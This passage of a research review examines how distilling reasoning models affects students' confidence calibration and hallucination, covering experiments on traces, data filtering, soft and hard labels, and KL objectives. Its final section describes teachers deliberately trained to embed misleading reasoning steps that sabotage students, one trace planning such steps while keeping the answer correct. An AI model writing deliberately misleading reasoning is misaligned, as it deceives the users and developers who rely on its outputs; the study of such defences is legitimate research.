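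Models can benefit from this style of reasoning without special training. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces into the prompts of three ordinary models as examples. All three models improved on every calibration measure on both sets of questions, while accuracy changed by at most three points. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The higher AUROC means that the model's confidence better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, rather than only becoming lower overall.

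It is unclear whether backtracking causes the better confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and marked every sentence in which a trace reached an answer. Between 84% and 89% of each model's traces reached only one distinct answer, but did so five to nine times on average. Most of the rechecking they recorded left the answer unchanged.

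At each of these sentences, Cheng and colleagues asked the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the model's average internal activations at low confidence from those at high confidence to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the model less likely to follow an answer with a word like "wait", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When they did this from the middle of a trace onwards, adding the direction shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens and subtracting it lengthened them by about 2,500, with little effect on accuracy.

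Low confidence seems to cause backtracking more than the reverse. A second direction, built from the difference between stopping and carrying on, controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but moved stated confidence by only about one point on the ten-point scale, compared with four to six. If that is right, part of the signal exists inside the model before any doubt appears in the text, and a student could in principle keep it without writing the doubt. But Cheng and colleagues measured confidence only after the model had reasoned to an answer, so it is still unknown whether a model that has not reasoned would have the same signal.

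### Token probability after a trace

The clearest evidence against reasoning concerns a different signal, the probability a model assigns to the answer letter it chooses. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) used this probability as the measure of confidence. They tested seven models, none of them reasoning models, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In one condition the models gave a true direct answer, replying with only the letter of an option. In the other they first reasoned in at least three steps.

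All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The probabilities of right answers were already higher, so they had less room to rise. ECE got worse for five of the models and improved for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy had also improved. To remove the effect of accuracy, Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. On those questions, ECE got worse for every model, rising from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

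One of their examples shows that confidence can rise even when the reasoning contradicts the answer. The model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, and then chose bradycardia, which is the right answer. Its confidence was about ten points higher than when it answered directly.

Fu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues less than they seem to. Both groups found that ordinary steps do not improve the calibration of ordinary models. Fu and colleagues also measured confidence at the end of a single trace, not over all the traces a model might write. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating confidence before thinking as the chance of solving the question and confidence after thinking as the chance that a particular answer is right. Fu and colleagues' results therefore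 do not show that reasoning makes the answer distribution overconfident.

### When more thinking stops helping

Even for stated confidence, more reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both long superseded, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. Since ECE fell by only about half as much as accuracy rose, the models must also have become more confident. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more.

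Mei and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE is just the average stated confidence. It rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. This increase harms users who get one of those answers, but it does not show that the models' confidence became worse at ranking answers, because it may have risen just as much on questions the models always got right. The experiment also had no condition without reasoning, so it only compares more reasoning with less.

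Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, did include a reasoning budget of zero. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess how the reports' authors had rated their confidence in each, from "low" to "very high".

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly |
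|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 (maximum) | 41.7% |

With 300 statements, the early gain of three points could easily be chance. The change in the model's bias was clearer. It overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second set of labels, which recorded how firmly an international cancer agency had linked substances to cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

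Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that longer reasoning harms calibration, but the task was to judge how sure other people are of a claim, not whether one's own answer is right. A model could be bad at guessing a panel's label for a claim about rainfall and still give low confidence to a date it had got wrong. The result is relevant mainly because reasoning pushed judgments towards certainty on questions where the model had little new evidence to find.

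Whether reasoning improves confidence may depend on whether further steps can turn up something new. In a science problem, they can uncover an error or rule out an option. But when a question asks for an obscure fact, the model either recalls it or does not, and after a while the trace can only repeat itself. Yoon and colleagues tried to extend their models' traces by adding "Wait," at the end and found no consistent improvement in calibration, even though the original traces had helped.

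In *Thinking Out Loud*, however, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on science questions. The models chose how long to reason, so a long trace usually meant the question was hard. In the budget experiments, researchers varied the length while keeping the questions the same.

Mei and colleagues gave a finished reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and asked the copy to look for flaws before rating the answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The method can't be used when a model answers directly, because there is no reasoning to check.

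### Hard facts and declining to answer

Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary models, models trained on reasoning traces and models trained further with reinforcement learning. One of the models trained on traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a distilled student that still reasons. On two years of AIME problems, its ECE was 0.240, compared with 0.752 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while its accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 9.7%. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 90% for the student and 85% for the ordinary model. The whole improvement in ECE then came from solving more problems, not from lower confidence. AUROC did improve, from 0.695 to 0.813.

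On SimpleQA the same student was worse calibrated than the ordinary model, with an ECE of 0.702 against 0.623. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite with the same two models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Two differences probably explain this. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, and when Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number, the student lost its advantage on NonambigQA too. SimpleQA's questions are also far harder. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely states a confidence below 55%, which hurts its calibration much more when it is right 7% of the time than when it is right half the time.

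The ordinary model had also declined many of the questions. Zeng and colleagues counted the responses without an attempted answer on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another set of factual questions.

| Model family | Ordinary | Trained on traces | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

The student attempted some questions that the ordinary 32B model declined to answer. It got 3.7% of them right with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of around 75%. This is close to what people fear distillation will produce, a model that invents answers and sounds fairly sure of them.

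Reasoning itself was probably not the cause. The student started from a base model, so it never had the training that taught its counterpart to decline. The prompt also asked for a "best guess", so a model that answered was following instructions. The student's high confidence is harder to explain. On questions that both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical, but the student's ECE was 0.640 and its counterpart's was 0.591.

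DeepSeek's much larger models behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, also declined to answer far less often than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, but it was better calibrated. On shared questions, R1 was right 34.6% of the time with an ECE of 0.317, against 27.5% and 0.496 for V3. By the same arithmetic as before, average confidence was about 66% for R1 and 77% for V3. Zeng and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more factual questions, so reasoning models do not always decline less often.

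Turning thinking on and off within one family of models gives equally mixed results. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models that take video decline questions that the video cannot answer. Thinking raised the rate at which a "Flash" model correctly declined by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the thinking counterpart of an "Instruct" model correctly declined less often than the "Instruct" model did. Cutting the reasoning budget of a "Pro" model made almost no difference. When the models failed to decline, 87% to 99% of their answers described things that were not in the video. *TRAPSBench* attributes the mixed results to how developers trained the models to reason. If so, a student's tendency to invent answers may depend more on its own training than on whether it writes a trace.

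### Confidence as readiness to commit

All these comparisons treat stated confidence as an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it mainly reflects the model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. The models then saw their answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know", a choice they had not known about when they stated their confidence.

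Stated confidence predicted the choice much better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all models, tests and ways of asking. The difference was about the same for the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models, so by this measure reasoning did not link confidence more closely to correctness.

Even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it would predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it gives, but some of those answers will still be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the non-reasoning models' token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer (median AUROC 0.64),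 but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49). So part of stated confidence appears to reflect the model's willingness to stand by an answer, independent of the evidence for it.

Some of this willingness may come from having given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting an answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it needs no reasoning trace, so a developer could use it with a student model that answers directly.

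In Kumaran's results, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for the models that did not reason, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. For the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where both were available. Kumaran attributes this to uncertainty that a reasoning model's final token probabilities miss. A student that answers without a reasoning trace does not have this problem, so its token probabilities may be a better guide to its uncertainty than any confidence score it has learned to write, even if the reverse was true of its teacher.

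## Whether training only on confident answers removes the examples of doubt

A student can learn when to be unsure only if its training data includes answers that deserve doubt, but developers usually filter that data. Some keep only the answers that match an answer key. Others, including Yu and colleagues, keep only the questions on which the teacher's answers mostly agreed. Both filters remove many of the teacher's mistakes, which should make the student more accurate. They also remove most of the questions on which the teacher was wrong or inconsistent, so the student's training data may contain no examples of low confidence.

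Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, faced this choice when they trained models to follow each answer with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They always included the model's correct answers. Its wrong answers, labelled with low confidence, might teach it to recognise its mistakes, but might also teach it to make them, so Hager and colleagues left their number as a setting for the developer to choose. The trained models had a higher AUROC than the same models prompted for their confidence in all four tests, by 0.09 to 0.24. Their accuracy was lower in all four, by 0.9 to 8.1 points, though training on wrong answers is only one possible cause. (If the sampled answers came with reasoning traces, the training examples included one, so these students could still reason.)

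### A filter tested on direct answers

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested such a filter with Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) as the student. The model gave a short answer to a trivia question and then its confidence as a percentage. It did not reason in writing before or after training, so the experiment shows the effect of the filter but not of removing a reasoning trace.

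Before training, the model's stated confidence was close to the maximum on 97.7% of questions, although only 57.2% of its answers were correct. That confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. Signals inside the model distinguished them better. The entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best of six probes had an AUROC of 0.837.

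Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 training questions and counted how many were right. The count set the confidence target, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with this target. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept a question only if the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. This filter dropped 893 questions. After the filtered run failed, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000.

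| | Before training | Trained with the filter | Trained without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | – | 1,107 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Confidence near the maximum | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |

The training targets explain the failure. In ten attempts at each question, the model was always right on 963 questions, always wrong on 729, and sometimes right on 308. The filter kept all of the first group, none of the second and 144 of the third, so 87% of the remaining examples had a target of 95%. Every answer in this training set was correct, so 95% was a reasonable confidence to state after each one. The student kept stating it on new questions, where only half of its answers were correct.

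Cacioli concludes that any filter that removes low-confidence examples guarantees failure, but one run on one small model can't establish that. About one in eight of the examples that passed the filter had a target below 95%, and a larger training set might contain enough of these for a student to learn from.

The improvement without the filter is exploratory, because Cacioli chose that run after seeing the first one fail. It also comes from a single run, and Cacioli does not explain why the paper's paired estimate of the gain in AUROC, 0.168, is smaller than the 0.220 difference between the two published scores. However, a control in which the targets were shuffled among the questions supports the result. AUROC was then 0.501, about chance, so the student had not gained merely by learning to write a wider range of percentages.

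The filter was meant to protect accuracy, but accuracy fell by 7.6 points with it and 7.5 points without it. The filtered training data contained no wrong answers, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop in that run. Because the student's answers changed along with its confidence, AUROC may have risen simply because the new answers were easier to sort into right and wrong.

Some of the signal carried over to MMLU, which was not part of the training, and AUROC there rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%, but 2,000 trivia questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much. Some of the gain may come from how the answers were read, because training had changed their format and Cacioli used a different program to read each model's responses.

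### A student with two levels of confidence

The unfiltered student almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It stated 5% on 494 questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and it stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%. Cacioli did not calculate ECE, but these figures are enough to do so:

ECE = (494/992) × |0.223 − 0.05| + (498/992) × |0.771 − 0.95| ≈ 0.18.

The original model's ECE must have been around 0.4, since it was almost always close to certain but was right 57% of the time. The new errors are in opposite directions and almost cancel, leaving an overconfidence gap of less than half a point. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove most of the calibration error on questions like these without changing AUROC, but it would not help a user rank two answers that were both given 95%. The training targets probably caused this, because 85% of them were at the extremes.

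Cacioli compares the student's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, and says the student recovers about 77.5% of that signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct samples, which requires the answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its self-consistency is 100%, but Cacioli's count is zero. The near-perfect score is unsurprising, because predicting whether an answer is right from how often the model gets that question right is close to looking up the answer.

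The percentage also overstates the recovery, because a signal with no information already has an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the student recovered (0.774 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5), or 55%. The entropy of the first token, which needed no training, recovered 40%.

Without an answer key, a developer would have to use how consistently the model gives the same answer as the target for its confidence, and this can preserve overconfidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1-mini learned to state its raw consistency, which was overconfident, its stated confidence was overconfident too.

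### Learning from mistakes without copying them

A developer can keep wrong answers in the training data as examples of low confidence without training the student to write them, because an answer and the confidence that follows it are separate tokens. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes CalibSFT, which trains on the confidence tokens of every response but on the reasoning and answer tokens of correct responses only. The student was Qwen3-8B, which still reasoned before answering. On eight mathematics benchmarks, its average ECE fell from 34.4% to 14.2% and its AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799, while accuracy fell by less than a point.

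Adding too many examples of doubt can make a student underconfident. Most of CalibSFT's confidence targets (61%) were at the extremes, as in Cacioli's data, so it draws equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This makes doubt more common in training than it was in the model's own results. On GSM8K, where the student was right 94.6% of the time, ECE rose from 3.4% to 30.6%. Overconfidence can account for at most 5.4 of those 30.6 points, because only 5.4% of the answers were wrong, so the rest is underconfidence.

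The student also had trouble with unfamiliar material. On eight sets of general questions, ECE fell from 46.9% to 25.5%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The student had become less confident overall, but its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. CalibSFT is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning that rewards good confidence estimates. With four of the five reward schemes tested, that second stage raised AUROC on these questions above 0.71.

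*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* trains an estimator on all the sampled answers without correctness labels, so it does not have to choose between right and wrong answers. The estimator performed about as well as repeated sampling, but neither method can detect errors that the model makes every time.

### Hard labels and soft labels

Even if a developer keeps every question, using hard labels can remove the teacher's doubt. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that hard labels make models overconfident, which encourages them to invent things.

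Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher's soft labels, and had them summarise news articles without reasoning first. With the heaviest soft-label weighting tested for each model, a score for whether the article supported the summary rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. A second score, based on the model's attention to the article, rose in three and fell in three. This is weak evidence that soft labels make models invent less. They also found that tuning Mistral-7B on hard labels made it more confident in its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but did not run the same test with soft labels.

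Their argument is also less general than it sounds, because hard labels sampled from a teacher still reflect its uncertainty on average, as in the seven-of-ten example. But *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampled hard labels and soft labels can produce different students when the data or the student's capacity is limited.

An older comparison is more useful for calibration itself. In *FIRST*, Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters from three families and measured their confidence on questions that they answered with a single token. In each family, one student learned from the dataset's hard labels, another from a larger teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens, and a third from the same probabilities after the researchers had adjusted them to minimise the teacher's ECE on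 separate questions. The table gives each student's ECE on CommonsenseQA, after training on similar questions, and on OpenBookQA, after training only on general instructions.

| Model family and test | Hard labels | Soft labels | Adjusted soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, CommonsenseQA | 11.8% | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2, CommonsenseQA | 14.0% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenLlama, CommonsenseQA | 10.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
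| Llama 1, OpenBookQA | 21.9% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2, OpenBookQA | 30.1% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenLlama, OpenBookQA | 16.1% | 13.7% | 8.2% |

Soft labels helped in every row, and adjusting them helped further, though on a third set of questions, BoolQ, the OpenLlama student did better with hard labels than with unadjusted soft ones. The teachers were miscalibrated, with ECEs of 10.2% to 13.2% on CommonsenseQA, and students trained on the teachers' raw probabilities were only slightly better. For example, when asked whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north, all three kinds of student wrongly chose Oslo. Their confidence was 92% after training on hard labels, 83% with soft labels and 52% with adjusted soft labels.

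### When soft labels carry the teacher's overconfidence

Soft labels, which are the teacher's output probabilities, can be a poor source of doubt when the teacher is badly calibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell used Qwen2.5-7B as a teacher on algebra problems with five options. Answering without reasoning, it averaged 74.5% confidence but was right only 44.7% of the time. The student, a classifier with 86 million parameters trained on those probabilities, had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, compared with 20% accuracy for random guessing.

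Brown and Russell describe this as the teacher's miscalibration transferring to the student. The overconfidence gap shrank from 30 points to 21, but the student was still badly overconfident, because it was half sure of its answers and right only about a quarter of the time.

When the student learned instead from a well-calibrated probe on the same teacher, its gap was only about six points, so replacing one set of soft labels with another removed most of the overconfidence. The probe had also learned from correct answers, so the improvement may not come from doubt that the teacher had but failed to express. The calibration comparison leaves out a student trained only on the correct answers, whose accuracy was almost identical (29.3% against 29.4%), so it does not show whether hard labels would have been worse.

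A student model can be better calibrated than the labels it learns from. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) trained BERT, a small text classifier, on probabilities that GPT-5-nano had stated in words, and BERT's own probabilities were better calibrated on average. The paper attributes this to training averaging over noisy labels. Averaging can smooth out errors that vary between similar questions, but it can't correct overconfidence on all of them.

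### Why developers may still want hard labels

Hard labels can improve accuracy when a student writes long responses. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher's tokens. Its average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 51.9% with soft labels, 52.5% with hard labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture of the two. Their best mixture reached 55.2%. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored lower with hard labels (16.4%) than with soft labels (23.3%).

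Mixing in hard labels made the student match its teacher less closely on text the teacher had written, but it helped when the student had to continue from its own text. At some points in a solution, one wrong token, such as a minus sign where there should be a plus, ruins everything after it. A soft label may leave some probability on the minus sign, while a hard label pushes almost all of it onto the token the teacher chose. Elsewhere, several words would do equally well, and soft labels preserve that variety. Hard labels also produced students with lower entropy, but Wang and colleagues focused on accuracy and did not test whether the sharper probabilities were calibrated.

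This advantage depends on an early mistake being able to spoil later tokens. A student that answers "Denmark" and stops produces almost no later tokens, so there is much less reason to accept sharper probabilities to gain accuracy. Longer direct answers do have later tokens that a mistake can spoil. In Kalwar and colleagues' graph-colouring task, each colour in the list restricts the ones that can follow, and a student trained on hard labels did well on familiar graphs.

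### Separating selection from the form of the label

The best evidence suggests that filtering the training examples makes stated confidence less informative. Both of Cacioli's runs gave the student one percentage per question, and removing the filter raised AUROC from 0.509 to 0.774. The unfiltered run also had more examples, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because the shuffled control had just as many and its stated confidence was not useful. Softening the answer labels in the filtered run would not have restored the missing low percentages.

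Shum and colleagues changed the labels but kept the training questions fixed, so selection cannot explain their results on answer probabilities. Averaged over the three model families on CommonsenseQA, switching from hard to soft labels cut ECE from 12.1% to 9.8%, and correcting the teacher's probabilities cut it to 4.7%. On these questions, the teacher's overconfidence therefore added about twice as much calibration error as the use of hard labels.

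Filtering for confident answers can also remove most of the difference between soft and hard labels. Suppose a teacher gives the same answer every time on half of the questions and splits 6 to 4 between two answers on the other half. If the developer drops the second half, every remaining soft label puts nearly 100% on one answer, so it is almost the same as a hard label. Yu and colleagues combined their filter with a majority vote, so to preserve the teacher's doubt, a developer would have to drop the filter and also replace the vote with sampled answers or soft labels.

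Another option, given an answer key, is to correct the teacher's wrong answers instead of dropping those questions. The student would still train on hard labels, but they would include answers it could not predict, which would encourage it to spread its probability across possible answers to similar questions. This would help only its answer probabilities. A student that states its confidence would still need examples in which the stated number is low.

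## Whether the student learns to guess what the teacher worked out

If a developer corrects the teacher's wrong answers, every training label is true, but the student may have no way of reaching some of them. One argument against distillation holds that such labels teach a student to make things up:

1. The teacher finds some answers by recalling or calculating things in its trace that the student cannot recall or calculate in a single pass.
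2. Training rewards the student for producing those answers anyway.
3. The student cannot learn how to reach them, so it learns the general habit of giving an answer of that form.
4. On new questions, it fills the form with invented content.

If this is right, a student can learn to hallucinate from training data that contains no false answers.

### Answers that only reasoning reaches

Yu and colleagues' mathematics student showed that a model can't do some calculations without the trace. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning also helps with simple factual questions, which seem less likely to need it because there is nothing to work out. They took three models that can answer with or without reasoning, sampled up to 100 answers to each question, and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised that count for every model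 on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one of them.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. The content of the trace also mattered, since giving the model a short list of related facts from the trace, with reasoning off, recovered most of the gain. A student that answers directly has neither the extra tokens nor the related facts.

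In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how many facts models store but cannot recall without thinking. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both now superseded, stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. Across models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it.

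There is good evidence that teachers can reach some answers only by reasoning first, but a student might still learn to give those answers directly. If the student is a copy of the teacher, the facts it needs are already in its weights, and training may make them easier to recall. A smaller student may never have stored those facts, so the argument that it learns to guess is much stronger.

### Skills transfer more easily than facts

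The loss affects how hard training pushes a student towards an answer it cannot reach. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with made-up facts, so that they could control what each model knew. Each fact was a table giving a random digit for every pair of input digits, so a model could only memorise it. The student learned 20 tables and practised chains of lookups, where each step uses the previous result. One teacher, a copy of the student, then learned five more tables. Another learned calculations that combine results from separate branches. Each teacher then taught the original student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

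On average across four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with structures that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. A control student, whose teacher had learned nothing new, solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables and 0.5% of seven-step chains.

The students still wrote out every step and always used the correct format. They carried each result into the next step and ended the answer properly, but most of the values they looked up were wrong. This looks like the habit the argument predicts, in which a model fills a correct form with invented content. However, the students had learned the format before distillation began, and the task gave them no way to decline. The experiment shows that a model can learn the form of an answer without the facts, but it doesn't show that distillation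 created the habit.

"Not new knowledge" is also a slight overstatement. A lookup is correct only if all four digits are right, and in one printed example the student wrote 0135 where the table gave 8135. If digit errors are independent, Qwen3-4B's 10.95% accuracy on lookups would correspond to about 57% accuracy per digit.

Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on single lookups from 10.95% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.1% for Gemma 2 2B. These scores were nearly the same whether the student or the teacher had written the training text.

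This happens because forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. As an invented example, suppose the right digit is 8 and the teacher gives it 99%, with the rest spread evenly. The student gives 99.1% to 0 and 0.1% to each other digit. The gradient that raises the student's score for 8 is 0.99 under forward KL and 0.014 under reverse KL, about 70 times smaller. If the student instead gave every digit 10%, the gradients would be 0.89 and 0.61. Reverse KL can therefore teach a fact to an unsure student, but hardly at all to one that is already confident in a wrong answer.

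The same pattern appeared with real facts. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about recent information until it answered 84.6% of them correctly, then used those same questions to distil it into a student with reverse KL. The student's accuracy went from 11.3% to 9.6%. On competition mathematics, a different teacher raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more problems out of 201. (The student of the factual teacher gained four.)

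Forward KL is only a partial remedy. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, distilled larger teachers into a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. With either measure, the student recalled fewer facts than it did after ordinary training on the same text. Before distillation, it had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher's predictions were most concentrated, but only 5% of those on which they were most spread out. On the facts with the most spread-out predictions, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as hard as ordinary training did. A teacher that has just finished a reasoning trace is usually confident in its answer, so this weakness should matter less for answers reached by reasoning.

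### Training on facts a model does not know

Before this work on distillation, John Schulman and others had conjectured that training a model to state facts it doesn't know would encourage it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2, an early Google model, which answered directly both before and after training. They sorted questions by how often the model already got them right, then varied the share of training questions it never got right.

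The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had previously known well was 95.6% at the early stopping point but 55.8% once it had learned all of those facts. The most useful training questions were ones the model sometimes got right. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, against 40.5% for the questions it knew best and 37.5% for unknown ones. The answers a teacher reaches by reasoning may therefore be good training data for a student copied from it, if the teacher sometimes gets them right when answering directly.

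Later experiments pointed to interference, in which new facts overwrite similar old ones, rather than a habit of answering. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries a set of fictional places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. A habit of answering should do the same damage in both cases, but with a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by at most four for the identifiers.

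This is strong evidence that interference causes the loss of old knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. The argument about distillation mainly concerns questions the student could never answer.

They also found that a form of distillation can help a model retain facts it already knows. When they penalized the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, the loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned almost all the new facts.

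The mix of training questions also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university. When every training example of one type was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts late in training reversed much of the damage. By analogy, the riskiest distillation set would be one in which, for some type of question, every answer is beyond the student.

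Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly. They proposed that a model that can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions learns the best single response to all of them:

P_unf = arg min over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples i,

where sᵢ is the training target and L is the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, P_unf gives each response the share it has among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this response whenever a new question was unfamiliar. Llama 2 7B, answering without reasoning, did so. After training on correct answers to every trivia question, it gave more and more false answers as the questions became less familiar. This is the best evidence for the last two steps of the argument, though the labels came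 from a dataset rather than from a reasoning teacher.

### Failures in deliberately misled students

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes distilled students that hallucinate confidently. Most of its evidence comes from teachers that the researchers deliberately made harmful to protect models from being copied. They used reinforcement learning to reward teachers both for right answers and for text to which a small reference model assigned low probability. One teacher's trace for a word problem about duck eggs contained plans to add misleading steps while keeping the final answer correct.

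Students of these modified teachers still reasoned before answering, but their accuracy fell sharply. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 74.4% to 26.3%, while its teacher scored 83.9%. Ordinary distillation did not cause the drop, because the same method with an unmodified teacher left the student at 74.0% on those questions and raised its accuracy on a harder knowledge test from 29.7% to 45.7%.

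Zhan and colleagues read cases where a misled student failed a question it used to get right, and used another model to find similar ones. On factual questions, the students wrote fluent but false statements. On reasoning problems, they often reached the right answer, rechecked it and switched to a wrong one. Other students repeated the same phrase or drifted from the required format. The paper does not report how often each failure occurred.

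It does report two related measurements. When a teacher continued from the text of a student that was about to abandon a right answer, it kept the answer 89% to 95% of the time. Unmodified teachers gave a higher score to a wrong student solution than to a right one on 22% to 66% of questions, depending on the models and the test. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary distillation because it means a capable teacher can often steer a student towards a wrong solution.

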